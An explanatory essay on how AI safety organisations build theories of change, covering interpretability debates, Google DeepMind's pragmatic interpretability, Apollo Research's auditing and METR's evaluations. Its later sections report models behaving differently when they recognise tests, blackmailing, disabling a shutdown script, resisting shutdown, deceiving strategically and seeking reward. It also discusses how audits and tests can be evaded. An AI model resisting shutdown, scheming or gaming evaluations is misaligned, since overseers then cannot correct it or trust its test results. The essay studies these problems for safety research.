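# Theories of change in AI safety organisations, and how they handle uncertainty and risk

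## What a theory of change is

A theory of change sets out how an organisation's activities lead, through intermediate outcomes, to a final goal, and states the assumptions behind each step. Charities, foundations, aid agencies and government departments write them, usually as a diagram of causes and effects with accompanying text. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), which guides civil servants in checking whether policies work, includes writing a theory of change in the first step of any evaluation. Organisations that work on AI safety, which means reducing the chance that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, have adopted the tool, although it is poorly suited to their goal.

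The parts of a theory of change have standard names. In a programme that hands out bednets against malaria, the inputs are the money, staff and nets, and the activity is distribution. Outputs are what the organisation itself produces, in this case households that own a net. Outcomes are what other people do differently as a result, such as sleeping under the net. Impact is the final effect on the world, which here is fewer deaths. A causal link connects each part to the next, and each link depends on assumptions, which are conditions outside the organisation's control that must hold for the link to work. For example, sleeping under a net saves lives only if the local mosquitoes bite at night, when people are in bed.

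A mission statement gives an organisation's goal but not how the organisation will reach it. A project plan lists tasks, dates and costs, but a team can complete every task on time without changing anything outside the organisation. Carol Weiss, the American evaluation researcher who popularised the phrase "theory of change", made a related distinction between implementation theory, which concerns carrying out the activities, and programme theory, which concerns the mechanisms by which they produce results. *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, an essay on her work, gives the example of a programme that staff carry out correctly and that gets good results, but for reasons its designers did not anticipate, which means its implementation theory was right but its programme theory was wrong.

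A logic model is closely related to a theory of change. It is a chart, usually read from left to right, with boxes for inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. The *Magenta Book* treats such charts as pictures of a theory of change and warns against mistaking them for the whole theory. BetterEvaluation, an online guide to evaluation methods, says the full theory also covers how the setting affects the results, what other projects contribute, which unintended effects might follow (good or bad), and what the organisation assumes. Most of these additions concern the causal links between the boxes, which a logic model shows as arrows without justifying them.

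### Where the idea came from

Evaluators had written about the theories behind social programmes since at least the early 1970s. The term "theory of change" spread from the Aspen Institute, an American policy organisation, where researchers in the 1990s were trying to evaluate "comprehensive community initiatives", foundation-funded efforts to improve schools, health care, housing and jobs together in one poor neighbourhood. Evaluators usually judge a programme by assigning some people to it at random and comparing them with the rest, but they could not feasibly do this with whole neighbourhoods. Weiss explained in *Nothing as Practical as Good Theory* (1995) why tracking local statistics was not an adequate substitute. A programme that reaches a few hundred residents barely changes a district-wide figure, which a factory closure or a new government scheme can change a great deal. Evaluators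 also did not know how many years the benefits would take to appear.

Weiss proposed instead to write down every step by which the programme was supposed to work, and then check whether each one happened. She split the theory behind a scheme that trains disadvantaged young people for jobs into fifteen "micro-steps": training exists in a place they can reach, they hear of it, they sign up, they attend, the teaching is good, they absorb it, they look for work, employers have vacancies and hire them, they stay, and so on. In practice many of these steps fail, for example because trainees drop out or the skills do not match the local market. Weiss reported that the best such schemes raised employment by perhaps 5 to 10 per cent compared with people who did not take part. This is less surprising given how many conditions must hold. If each of the fifteen held for nine trainees in ten, independently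 of the others, all fifteen would hold for only about one trainee in five.

Evaluators cannot tell from an employment figure alone at which step the scheme lost its trainees, which was the main thing they wanted to learn. They also cannot tell whether the theory was wrong from the start. The scheme is based on the assumption that young people lack work because they lack skills and habits. If the true cause is a shortage of entry-level jobs, better teaching will not help, however faithfully the staff deliver it.

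In *Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives*, a progress report from the late 1990s, James Connell and Anne Kubisch turned the idea into a procedure. Planners start from the long-term outcome, work backwards to the conditions it needs, and choose activities last. The resulting theory should be plausible, doable and testable. If everyone agrees beforehand that certain activities, in a certain setting, should produce certain outcomes, and this then happens roughly as expected, evaluators can credit the programme. Connell and Kubisch conceded that this is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison gives. In *Facing the Challenge of Evaluating a Complex, Multi-Site Initiative*, Weitzman and Silver report that some researchers doubt whether the approach can deal with rival explanations at all. The doubt is reasonable, because a local boom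 could raise attendance, hiring and wages in the order the theory predicts. Tracking the steps is better for locating a failure, such as classes that nobody attended and so could not have led to new jobs, than for proving a success.

Connell and Kubisch also found that people agree easily on the final goal, because it is broad, and on the first activities, because these are about to begin, but have trouble with the steps in between. When asked what they would be doing in year five, participants commonly answered, "Ask us in the fourth year, and we'll tell you."

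### One example, link by link

*Nailing the basics* (2023) is a guide from Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that trains people to found charities. It uses the example of a programme in India that aims to get more children immunised by keeping immunisation camps reliably open and paying families whose children receive their vaccines. The programme's theory of change is short enough to give in full.

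| Link | What must hold | How an evaluator can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Funding leads to camps that open on schedule | Nurses turn up and vaccine arrives | Visit camps unannounced |
| The offer of payment leads to payment | Parents know of the offer and nobody diverts the money | Match payments to vaccination records and ask parents |
| Open camps and payments lead parents to bring their children | Parents trust the camps and can spare the time | Count the children and survey parents who stay away |
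| A first visit leads to a full course | The payment still matters to parents months later | Count returns for booster shots |
| A full course leads to less disease and fewer deaths | The vaccines work and these children were at risk | Use existing medical research and check local disease rates |

If the camps open on time and the payments go out but attendance stays flat, the problem is in the third row. Raising the payment or sending someone the villagers trust to talk to parents might help, but buying more vaccine would not.

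The last row needs little new work. Weiss pointed out that evaluators of anti-smoking programmes need only count the people who quit, because earlier research has established that quitting improves health. Vaccines are a similar case. Charity Entrepreneurship still advises organisations to write down the final link. An organisation that stops at "more children immunised" may choose districts with good clinics, where immunising is easy, over districts where the diseases kill more children.

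An evaluator can also compare villages that have the programme with similar villages that do not. The villages without it give an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the organisation's work. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in testing anti-poverty programmes, estimated this programme's cost-effectiveness.

### Why AI safety is a hard case

Different kinds of AI safety organisation rely on different people to act. Research groups look for ways to make AI systems behave as intended, or to detect when they do not, and need developers to use their findings. Outside evaluators test developers' systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour so that someone can act before harm occurs. Training programmes prepare people for careers in the field. Policy institutes study what governments could do and advise them. In *Advanced AI governance*, Matthijs Maas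 (2023) sorts such research into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies options and work that recommends some of them. Campaigns try to persuade the public and legislators to support limits on AI development, or in some cases a halt. Developers with a safety mission build advanced AI themselves, on the theory that the world is safer if careful companies are among the leaders.

One could draw up a table like the one above for any of these organisations, and the early rows would be manageable. A research group can count its papers and ask developers whether they have adopted a method. The last row is harder to fill in because the impact these organisations want is that a catastrophe does not happen, and if it does happen, the lesson comes too late to use. They also can't use the anti-smoking shortcut, since no body of past cases shows that a given intermediate result, such as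 adoption of a particular test, lowers the chance of catastrophe by a known amount. Charity Entrepreneurship notes that charities in general get poor feedback, because a business with a bad idea runs out of customers while an ineffective charity "may limp along for years". The problem is worse for AI safety organisations, which can publish widely cited papers for a decade without knowing whether they have made anyone safer.

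AI safety also has no comparison group, because there is only one world. The Aspen evaluators could not randomise neighbourhoods, but they at least had several. If there has been no catastrophe by 2040, every organisation in the field can claim some of the credit, and someone who always thought the danger was imaginary can cite the same evidence.

The conditions that a theory of change depends on can also change faster than the research. Connell and Kubisch told planners to allow for school-board elections and changes in state funding, which follow a known schedule. In AI, a new model, a policy change at one company or a change of government can undermine an assumption within months, before many research projects are finished. A theory of change that was sound when the organisation wrote it may have a step that no longer holds by the time the results are ready.

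The work may also backfire. A method that makes a system more obedient may make it more useful too, and so bring in money for building the next one. Many theories of change don't distinguish between risk to the plan, which is the chance that an assumption fails and the work achieves nothing, and risk from the plan, which is the chance that the work makes the outcome worse. The *Magenta Book* recommends writing a "negative programme theory", a list of all the reasons why the steps might not happen. This is a good way to find risks to the plan, but it won't by itself reveal risks from the plan, because a project can do harm even when every step works as intended.

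A project's chance of failing and its chance of doing harm need separate treatment, as some invented figures show. A project with a 5 per cent chance of preventing a harm of 100 units, and no chance of causing any, is worth 5 units on average. That may justify running it even though it will very probably fail. If the project also has a 3 per cent chance of causing a harm of 200 units, the average falls to minus 1, and the organisation would do better not to run it. A donor who hears only about the chance of preventing harm will think well of the project in both cases.

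Nobody can fill in such figures with confidence. Planners speak of deep uncertainty when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. An insurer can estimate from decades of claims roughly how many houses will burn, though not which ones, so its uncertainty is not deep. The sponsor of a job-training scheme could also draw on the record of earlier schemes. Advanced AI has no such record. Informed people disagree about whether highly capable systems would escape human control, how soon anyone could build them, and how much benefit it is right to give up for a given gain in safety. Averaging their estimates does not settle the matter. If one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent and another puts it at 50, the average is about 25, which neither believes, and a plan based on it may be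 wrong whichever of them is right.

### Neighbouring terms

People who work on AI governance use several terms for this kind of reasoning, including "theory of impact", "path to impact", "theory of change" and "theory of victory". Maas's survey of the field's vocabulary, *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023), says that all four link immediate interventions or policy proposals to eventual goals. They differ mainly in where the writer starts. Someone who asks about a paper's theory of impact or path to impact usually already has the paper and wants to know how it could matter. A theory of change covers an organisation's work as a whole. A theory of victory starts from the goal, describing an end state in which the world has averted catastrophe and a path to it. *AI governance needs a theory of victory* urges organisations in the field to state theirs openly.

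Maas adds a broader term, the "strategic approach", for a cluster of views that tend to go together: assumptions about the technology and its governance, a theory of victory, a reading of history and preferred analogies, and a set of intermediate goals that guide near-term work. The term is useful because organisations often disagree about strategic approach while appearing to argue about a single proposal. Two groups may back the same testing requirement, one as a first step towards a halt and the other as a way to make a halt unnecessary.

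### What critics say about the tool

Evaluators have been among the sharper critics of theories of change. Rogers (2007), in *Theory-Based Evaluation*, found that programme theory had become common and was often used simplistically. For *Theories of Change in Reality* (2024), the editors Koleros, Adrien and Tyrrell asked nearly thirty evaluators for essays on the tool's strengths and limits, and several contributors observe that the diagrams tend to leave out unintended consequences. Critics also often complain that boxes and arrows suggest a straight line, while real change involves feedback loops and several routes at once. Weiss made part of this point in 1995 when she wrote that a counselling programme may help a young woman through emotional support, the counsellor's example, practical advice or referrals, and that an evaluator should follow each route until its effects fade. The *Magenta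 Book* likewise allows for feedback loops. The method therefore doesn't require straight lines, but people keep drawing them because they are easier to explain to a board.

It is also easier to explain to a donor. Charity Entrepreneurship describes an incentive to pad theories of change with extra activities, because many donors are impressed by a long list. Weiss warned that an organisation that publishes its assumptions invites attack from people who dispute them, and that shrewd local actors prefer not to reveal everything. The published version may therefore differ from the one that staff work by, and an outsider who checks only the published one will learn little about the organisation.

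Another problem is that many organisations write a theory of change in their first months and never look at it again, a mistake that Charity Entrepreneurship calls "set and forget". Mary Tangelder, who has led many sessions where staff write these documents, titled her essay in the 2024 collection "How to ensure no-one uses your theory of change". Another contributor, Bob Williams, asks why evaluators so rarely write a theory of change for their own evaluations.

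People in philanthropy have argued for years about the value of theories of change. G. Albert Ruesga of the Greater New Orleans Foundation attacked the tool in "Philanthropy's Albatross", and Paul Brest defended it in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* in 2010. The best reply to the critics comes from Weiss, who argued that every programme acts on some theory of how it will work, even if nobody has written it down. An organisation that refuses the exercise therefore misses a chance to examine assumptions it is making anyway. Weiss added that some programme staff valued the exercise as much as the evaluation that followed. There is less evidence that it improves results. *Theory based evaluation in practice* (Birckmayer and Weiss, 2000) looked at six published evaluations of this type. In one or more of them, the method had identified unnecessary components or shown how hard it was to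 expand a successful pilot, but the evaluators did not always make clear how their data related to the theory. The sample is small, and it shows what evaluators learned rather than whether programmes improved.

In its guide defending theories of change, Charity Entrepreneurship claims that it is very common for non-profits to have a poor one or none that is public. This includes organisations in effective altruism, the movement for finding the most effective ways to do good, which has provided much of the funding for AI safety. The claim is based on experience rather than a count, and Charity Entrepreneurship has a stake in it because it teaches the method. It also admits that its own website had no theory of change until the day it published the guide. A missing or poor theory of change matters more to a funder of AI safety work than to a funder of bednets, who can send someone to check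 whether people sleep under them. Outsiders can't see the final outcome of AI safety work, so the written chain of reasoning is a large part of what they have to judge.

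## How research and evaluation groups expect their findings to reduce risk

A technical research group usually hopes to reduce risk in three steps. It makes a discovery, such as a way to tell when an AI model is lying. The companies that develop AI systems adopt the method, and the systems they release are less dangerous as a result. For this to work, the finding must be true and still hold for the next generation of models. The method must catch problems that the developer would otherwise have missed, and must need little enough computing power to run on the largest systems. Somebody with authority over those systems must also learn about it. Outside evaluators rely on similar steps, but they judge one particular system, so they need the developer to give them access at the start and act on their judgement at the end.

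Researchers have argued at length about this chain in the case of interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. A large language model computes its answers from billions of numbers set during training, and even its developers can't tell from those numbers why it gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to identify the computations behind a model's behaviour and, in its most ambitious form, to reverse-engineer the entire model.

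### Twenty routes to impact, and an attack on them

Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collects about twenty arguments he had heard for why interpretability research would make a catastrophe less likely. They differ mostly in who has to act on the findings. In some, other safety researchers could see why a model misbehaves and so correct it faster. In others, a developer inspects a finished model for signs of deception and releases it only if it passes, or uses interpretability tools during training to reward the right reasoning as well as the right answer. Other arguments depend on regulators, who could require inspections, on rival companies, who could check each other's systems and so trust each other more, or on sceptics, who might agree to slow down if someone showed them a model that behaved well but was deceptive.

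Most of these routes depend on first being able to explain what the largest models are doing internally, so having many routes adds less safety than it seems to. If nobody can explain this, the inspections, the regulation and the mutual checking all fail together. Nanda did include a fallback in case interpretability turns out to be harder than he hoped. He suggested that detecting deception might only require looking at random parts of a model, which is much less demanding than a full inspection.

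Nanda asked a small discussion group to score the theories out of ten. They ranked helping other safety researchers first. Among the highly rated theories, they disagreed most about inspecting a finished model. Nanda favoured inspection because training never gives a model feedback on how it represents its thoughts internally, so a model that deceives perfectly in its answers may be unable to hide the deception from someone looking inside. He doubted that the same tools could be used during training, because training would teach the model to pass their checks without removing the problem. Others in the group preferred using the tools during training to inspecting a finished model. They argued that a sophisticated deceiver might learn to hide its thinking from an inspector, but that it has to develop from an unsophisticated one, which the tools could catch and correct during training.

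Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) began as a critique of Nanda's list. Segerie mainly argued that any safety task people want to use interpretability for could probably be done better without it. He also complained that interpretability researchers pursue too many goals at once, and warned that their work could help developers build more powerful systems.

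Nanda claimed that interpretability would help to predict future systems, but Segerie responded that it tends to explain discoveries after they have been made. Nanda's example was induction heads, parts of a model that appear suddenly during training and let it continue a pattern from earlier in a text. According to Segerie, researchers could already see the sudden gain by testing whether the model could copy random sequences, and examining its internals only showed them which parts were responsible.

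Segerie spent longer on deception, which he called the main motivation for the field. He cited safety researcher Evan Hubinger's eight-level ladder of interpretability, on which only levels seven and eight offer any way to combat deception, and put the field at level two. He also quoted Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for finding itself in a jungle. A popular idea at the time was to list every "feature" in a model, meaning every concept it represents internally, and check the list for dangerous ones. Segerie replied that danger is not a property of single features. If part of an image model responds to guns, the model may be dangerous, or it may simply be able to recognise a gun. He predicted that if Google DeepMind ever announced it had found deception in a language model,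 ordinary prompting would have played a large part in finding it.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in the essay's comments that this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He said that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical uses, and that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was. He wrote that many of Segerie's objections took the form "I don't see how", but that nobody sees how to do something until someone invents the technique. Segerie replied that this argument "proves too much", because it would excuse any research programme from scrutiny. A researcher at Google DeepMind defended the company's interpretability work more modestly, as mainly a bet on creating new capabilities that later safety techniques could use.

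Hubinger objected to how Segerie had used his views. He thought that catching deception with interpretability was very hard, but that the other methods were even harder. For example, reading the reasoning a model writes out before answering won't reveal deception that the model doesn't write down. This is a better reply than the appeal to Galileo because it compares interpretability with its alternatives, as someone deciding where to work needs to do.

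Segerie later conceded that some of his claims were no longer correct and that he had become more hopeful about interpretability, largely because of a technique called the sparse autoencoder. By then, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind was losing confidence in the technique.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Robert Wiblin introduced a 2025 interview with Nanda by reporting that the most ambitious vision Nanda had once had for the field was "probably dead". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda, Josh Engels, Arthur Conmy and colleagues, later gave a fuller account. The team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its guiding goal. It would now use whatever method worked to address problems that stand between today's models and a safe outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people).

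The team's experience with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of its time in 2024, is the best evidence in the account. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a short list of active features, each of which ideally matches a concept people recognise. Researchers measured how accurately they could rebuild the original activity from a list of a given length. Accuracy improved, but Nanda and colleagues could not say what the improvement meant. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible.

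The team learned more once it tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on their features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Results on making a model forget specific knowledge were also poor. Sparse autoencoders were useful for finding things that nobody was looking for, such as internal signals that indicate whether a model knows any facts about the person or thing in a question. The team concluded that the technique was useful, but not enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it.

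The second case came from Anthropic. When it ran its existing tests for misaligned behaviour on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic suppressed this recognition by subtracting a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that researchers can add or subtract while the model runs. Misaligned behaviour then appeared at a rate of about 8 per cent. The vector that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not produce a better one.

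Nanda and colleagues caution that the vector might contain concepts related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour it appeared to reveal. They doubt that this happened. Even if they are right, the steering only corrected a measurement, and whether the model became safer depended on how Anthropic used that measurement.

In the third case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was due to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Nanda's team read the model's written reasoning, without examining its internals, and found it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models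 still occasionally resisted. The case fits Segerie's claim that simpler methods are often enough, although it involved a misunderstanding rather than deception.

Nanda and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the change of direction they argue for. They say they actually base their view on what they learned over many projects, which an outsider can't check. The sparse autoencoder result is stronger evidence than the other two examples because the team had made a prediction, had good reason to want it to come true, and reported that it had failed. The result shows that one technique disappointed and that the field had been measuring progress badly. It is weaker evidence that nobody will ever reverse-engineer a large model, which Nanda and colleagues do not claim.

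They acknowledge obstacles. Larger sparse autoencoders still leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When a researcher disables one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which makes the results hard to interpret. Models now also use outside tools over long series of steps, so researchers have far more computation to explain.

Another reason for the change was that models had become more interesting to study. Researchers had theorised for years that a model might behave differently when it recognised a test, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs of it. Once models in use showed the behaviour, a team could test remedies on them.

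The team's new procedure gives each project a small theory of change. The researchers start with a route to a safe outcome, such as being able to judge how well aligned future models are. They then pick an intermediate goal, which they call a North Star, such as stopping models from acting differently under test. Next they choose a proxy task that they can try on a current model and could clearly fail, such as suppressing a known case of that behaviour. Success at a good proxy task would change the researchers' minds about whether they were getting closer to the North Star. Nanda and colleagues warn that a proxy can mislead if people optimise too hard for it. A lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie.

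They also advise trying the simplest methods first, partly because of the second link in the chain. More complex techniques are harder to run on the largest models, and if a technique is too complicated, "no one will use it". Research teams inside Google DeepMind and Anthropic have an advantage because the people who might adopt their methods are colleagues. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff work on pragmatic interpretability.

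### Starting from the goal or from what looks promising

The argument about interpretability reflects a broader disagreement about how to choose research. Some researchers start from an outcome and work back to a project that would help bring it about, which Ngo called back-chaining in 2023. Others start from whatever is tractable or surprising and trust that understanding it will turn out to be useful, which Ngo called forward-chaining. Ngo complained that safety researchers did too much back-chaining and most machine learning researchers too much forward-chaining.

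In a comment on the pragmatic turn, Ngo argued more forcefully for following promising results. He wrote that it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance for the most important breakthroughs. Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would affect the world, especially before he had invented it, and a rule that research must have an impact within ten years would have excluded him. Ngo worries that constant attention to impact steers people away from the open-ended curiosity that produces such work. If he is right, back-chaining would prevent some discoveries, and the loss would be hard to see because nobody would know what they had missed.

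The best counterargument is that researchers easily fool themselves. The work on sparse autoencoders was interesting, popular and apparently improving, and Nanda and colleagues believe they would have struggled to judge it confidently without practical tests. They accept that basic science may produce the biggest insights and that part of the field should pursue it. But they expect too many people to choose it, because researchers enjoy it, so they think the next person to join the field would usually do more good on a task with a clear test.

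Newton is also a weaker example than he seems, because people remember the curious investigations that changed the world and forget the larger number that led nowhere. His mechanics also had centuries to produce its benefits. Nanda and colleagues think AGI is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that they favour work that would be useful in that time. Someone who confidently expects AGI much later has less reason to hurry. Nanda and colleagues would want regular feedback even if AGI were twenty years away, because they think long-term progress generally consists of shorter steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay against the new approach, concedes that it is hard to persuade people to make a slow bet on understanding when safety pressure is high and time is short.

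The Sonnet 4.5 case, which Nanda and colleagues present as a model of pragmatic research, began with a question rather than a theory of change. Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more. Lindsey told Nanda and colleagues that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research. A related project began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. The researchers tried things for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to the character. This gave them the idea of testing whether strengthening it would make the model harder to manipulate. Nanda's own team generally aims to learn within two weeks whether a line of research is working, and advises extending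 an exploration at most once if no proxy task has turned up. Applied strictly, that rule could have ended the Assistant project before the researchers found the direction.

Nanda and colleagues answer that Lindsey's team is unusual. It is among the first to examine each new Anthropic model, so it has a good chance of finding something wherever it looks, and it has excellent judgement about which findings to pursue. That is plausible, and it means the advice should vary between researchers. A team with early access to new models can rely more on curiosity than a student with an old, small model.

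The two sides differ less in practice than their slogans suggest. Ngo agreed in 2023 that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability, and he argued for forward-chaining partly on the grounds that it finds lines of work that give useful feedback. Nanda and colleagues also want feedback, and they accept exploration if it starts in a setting that resembles future systems and ends with a test. They still disagree about what kind of feedback a researcher should accept. Ngo is satisfied with learning something deep and true about how models work, whereas Nanda's team wants evidence that people can use the knowledge.

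### Apollo Research's theory of auditing

Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests AI systems for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. In its launch announcement, it gave four ways it might reduce risk. Its research might be useful to others even if no developer let it test a leading model. With access, it could find deceptive models before release. Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour might shift the burden of proof onto developers to show that their systems are safe, as in medicine and aviation. It could also give technical advice to governments.

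Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) set out the reasoning in more detail a few months later. Its main argument is that auditing can give developers more than one attempt at alignment. Without good tests, a company may release a misaligned system without realising it, so its first attempt has to succeed. If auditors can catch the problem during training or before release, the company can try another method and test again, as engineers do in other fields. An audit that finds only some of the flaws still helps. Apollo named eight assumptions behind this argument and eight limits, most of which correspond to steps in a single causal chain.

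| Link | What must hold | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A developer lets an outsider examine its system | Only a few organisations can build the most powerful systems, audits are affordable, and regulations require independent ones | Developers choose their own auditors and pick cheap, lenient ones |
| The auditor finds a dangerous ability or tendency | Interpretability improves, nobody trains systems to pass the tests, and the system cannot escape during training | Tests of behaviour prove that a danger is present but never that it is absent |
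| The developer changes the system or holds it back | Regulations demand specific action after a worrying result | The auditor's advice is not binding and the developer ignores it |
| Repeated attempts produce a safe system | Work on current kinds of AI system is a productive way to solve alignment | Abilities jump suddenly and the new systems fool every test at once |

Apollo described five kinds of audit, and testing systems was only one of them. Auditors could also examine training plans, to prevent dangerous systems from being created, and release plans, including who gets access and which tools the system can use. Security audits would reduce the risk of a system being stolen or escaping, and in governance audits, auditors would check whether developers and regulators are set up to make responsible decisions. Apollo did not expect one organisation to do all of this, and suggested, for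 example, that cybersecurity firms or even intelligence agencies might be best at security.

Some of the limits Apollo listed arise even when an audit goes well. An auditor may find that a system is unsafe without knowing how to correct it. If developers keep discarding the systems that fail, those that remain may include the ones best at deceiving the tests. Audits may also give false assurance, or give a company an excuse to do less safety work itself. Apollo also acknowledged that, with only a handful of leading developers as customers, an auditor like itself has a reason to please them. It compared this to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis and argued that regulators, not developers, should choose the auditor.

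Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, a page on its current work, lists sixteen assessments of new models or groups of models between August 2024 and July 2026. Apollo had no guarantee of access when it started, so the first link in the theory has held better than a sceptic might have expected. Twelve of the assessments are of OpenAI's models, three of Anthropic's and one of Meta's. These counts don't measure revenue, but they show that Apollo's access is concentrated in the way it warned about.

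When Apollo Research launched in 2023, it said that ideally philanthropic or public money would fund it completely, and that selling audits or tools might create the wrong incentives, though it left open a limited for-profit structure. In January 2026 it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal purpose beyond profit, and called this the best way to achieve its mission. The change makes its earlier concern about incentives more relevant, though it doesn't show that Apollo's judgements have softened.

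Apollo Research originally planned to break deception down into simpler parts, such as having goals and being aware of one's situation, and to test for those, because this would be safer than testing for the whole. It later reported in a note that its tests of such precursors had limited power to predict how models did on its scheming tests. An auditor relying on the simpler tests could therefore have missed scheming.

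Apollo has also changed how it states its conclusions. In late 2025 it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2 were probably not capable of causing a catastrophe by scheming. In its summaries for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026), it reported no evidence of substantially higher risk than in the comparison models. Such a comparison is easier to support but less informative, because a new model can be no riskier than a dangerous predecessor and still be dangerous. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

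In 2025 Apollo moved beyond finding faults and worked with OpenAI on a training method that significantly reduced covert misbehaviour but did not eliminate it. This partly addresses Apollo's own complaint that auditors can't tell developers what to do. A July 2026 paper examines whether visible misbehaviour has fallen recently because models are becoming aligned or only because they are getting better at doing what they think will earn reward. It found that the training developers use in production makes models seek reward more. Apollo now also calls for outsiders to assess whole training runs, which is close to the second of its five kinds of audit from 2023. Outsiders can see how a model behaves by examining the finished version, but they may need its training history to know why.

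### METR's emphasis on avoiding surprise

METR, a non-profit evaluator, has a looser theory of change. Its best-known product is a graph of how long a task AI models can complete half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert would take. This is the graph in the title of an interview with METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, *The most important graph in AI right now*. The measurement does not test for a particular danger, so it is less directly connected to a safer outcome than a test for deception is.

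In a 2026 online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post about changes to Anthropic's safety policy, Barnes explained how METR's work is meant to reduce risk. She wrote that METR wants to prevent AI from taking the world by surprise. It tries to keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and does the research it needs to continue doing so. She thinks it is valuable to have an expert organisation that is independent of the AI companies and can advise the world. Such an organisation, in her view, should be "boring and neutral and straightforward" and should aim to explain rather than persuade.

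Barnes gave three examples of how METR might reduce risk. If politicians later become much more willing to act, METR could help make their response better informed. It could review companies' safety measures and find weaknesses the companies had missed. It could also make companies more likely to disclose incidents in which a system misbehaves, and make it more likely that somebody analyses those incidents well. Barnes thought the broad theory had stayed fairly constant, though she said she might once have put more emphasis on companies' promises to stop or add protections if their systems reached certain levels of ability.

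A critic in the same discussion had said he could not see exactly how METR's measurements make the world better, though he agreed that it is generally good for people to understand what is happening. The criticism is partly fair, because Barnes's first example depends on a political change that METR does not try to bring about, and nobody can say whether it will come in time. On the other hand, METR needs fewer specific things to go right than Apollo does. Its approach is a sort of forward-chaining applied to politics, in that a reliable account of what AI systems can do might help a legislator, a journalist or a worried company director, and METR does not have to know beforehand which of them will use it.

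Within this theory, METR's neutral tone helps protect its credibility, since an evaluator that campaigned for a particular law would give that law's opponents a reason to dismiss its measurements. But neutrality also means the measurements can reduce risk only if someone else draws the conclusion and argues for it.

### From a finding to a decision

Evaluators need access from developers before they can find anything. Barnes wrote in an earlier comment that METR was short of capacity and could not promise thorough tests for every leading company at short notice, but that the companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck. She did not accept that companies were eager for outside oversight and only lacked someone to provide it. Some forms of oversight would require little from METR, such as reviewing a company's plans for its own tests or placing an employee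 inside the company to observe how it works. She also wanted to correct the impression that METR officially oversaw all the leading developers and would raise the alarm if something was wrong.

Evaluators also need access to the right version of a model. Apollo Research has often tested an early snapshot or a near-final version, which may differ from what the public receives. It reported in May 2025 that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. Such a result is most useful while the developer can still retrain the model, but the public will then use a different version, which also has to be tested. Tests also become less useful as models get better at recognising when they are being tested and behaving better because of it.

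If an evaluator gets access and finds a serious problem, the developer hears first, and can retrain the model, restrict it, delay it or release it as planned. Apollo Research wrote in 2023 that the decision rested with the developer, since auditors could only make recommendations, and that audits had little point if nothing followed from them. The developer has a commercial reason to release the model, which grows with the same abilities that make the model worrying. Refusing to give an opinion is one of the few sanctions an evaluator has, but it did not stop Anthropic from releasing Claude Opus 4.6 without a formal assessment from Apollo.

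Evaluators can also take their concerns outside the company. Apollo promised at its launch that if its tools proved inadequate for dangerous models, it would say so publicly and argue against building such models. Barnes, writing about researchers and company staff in general, herself included, described why such criticism is difficult. Confidentiality agreements forbid people to discuss what they learned inside a company. A company can also become a little less keen to work with someone who has criticised it, without breaking any agreement. Many researchers would also rather be neutral experts than campaigners. Evaluators rely on the companies they may need to criticise for access, and those with the most valuable findings are the most dependent.

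A public warning still needs someone with the power to act on it, such as a regulator, a large customer or the company's own board. Even if they do act, a less careful competitor may release a similar system some months later. Apollo Research counts even that delay as a benefit, because other safety research can continue in the meantime. How much the delay helps depends on whether that research produces something developers will use before the delay ends.

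## How training, policy and campaign groups expect to change what others do

Training programmes, policy institutes and campaigns try to reduce risk mainly by changing what other people do. Outputs such as fellows and briefings are easy to count, but it is harder to credit these groups with outcomes, because a researcher who takes a job or a minister who backs a bill usually has several reasons for doing so.

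### Training new researchers

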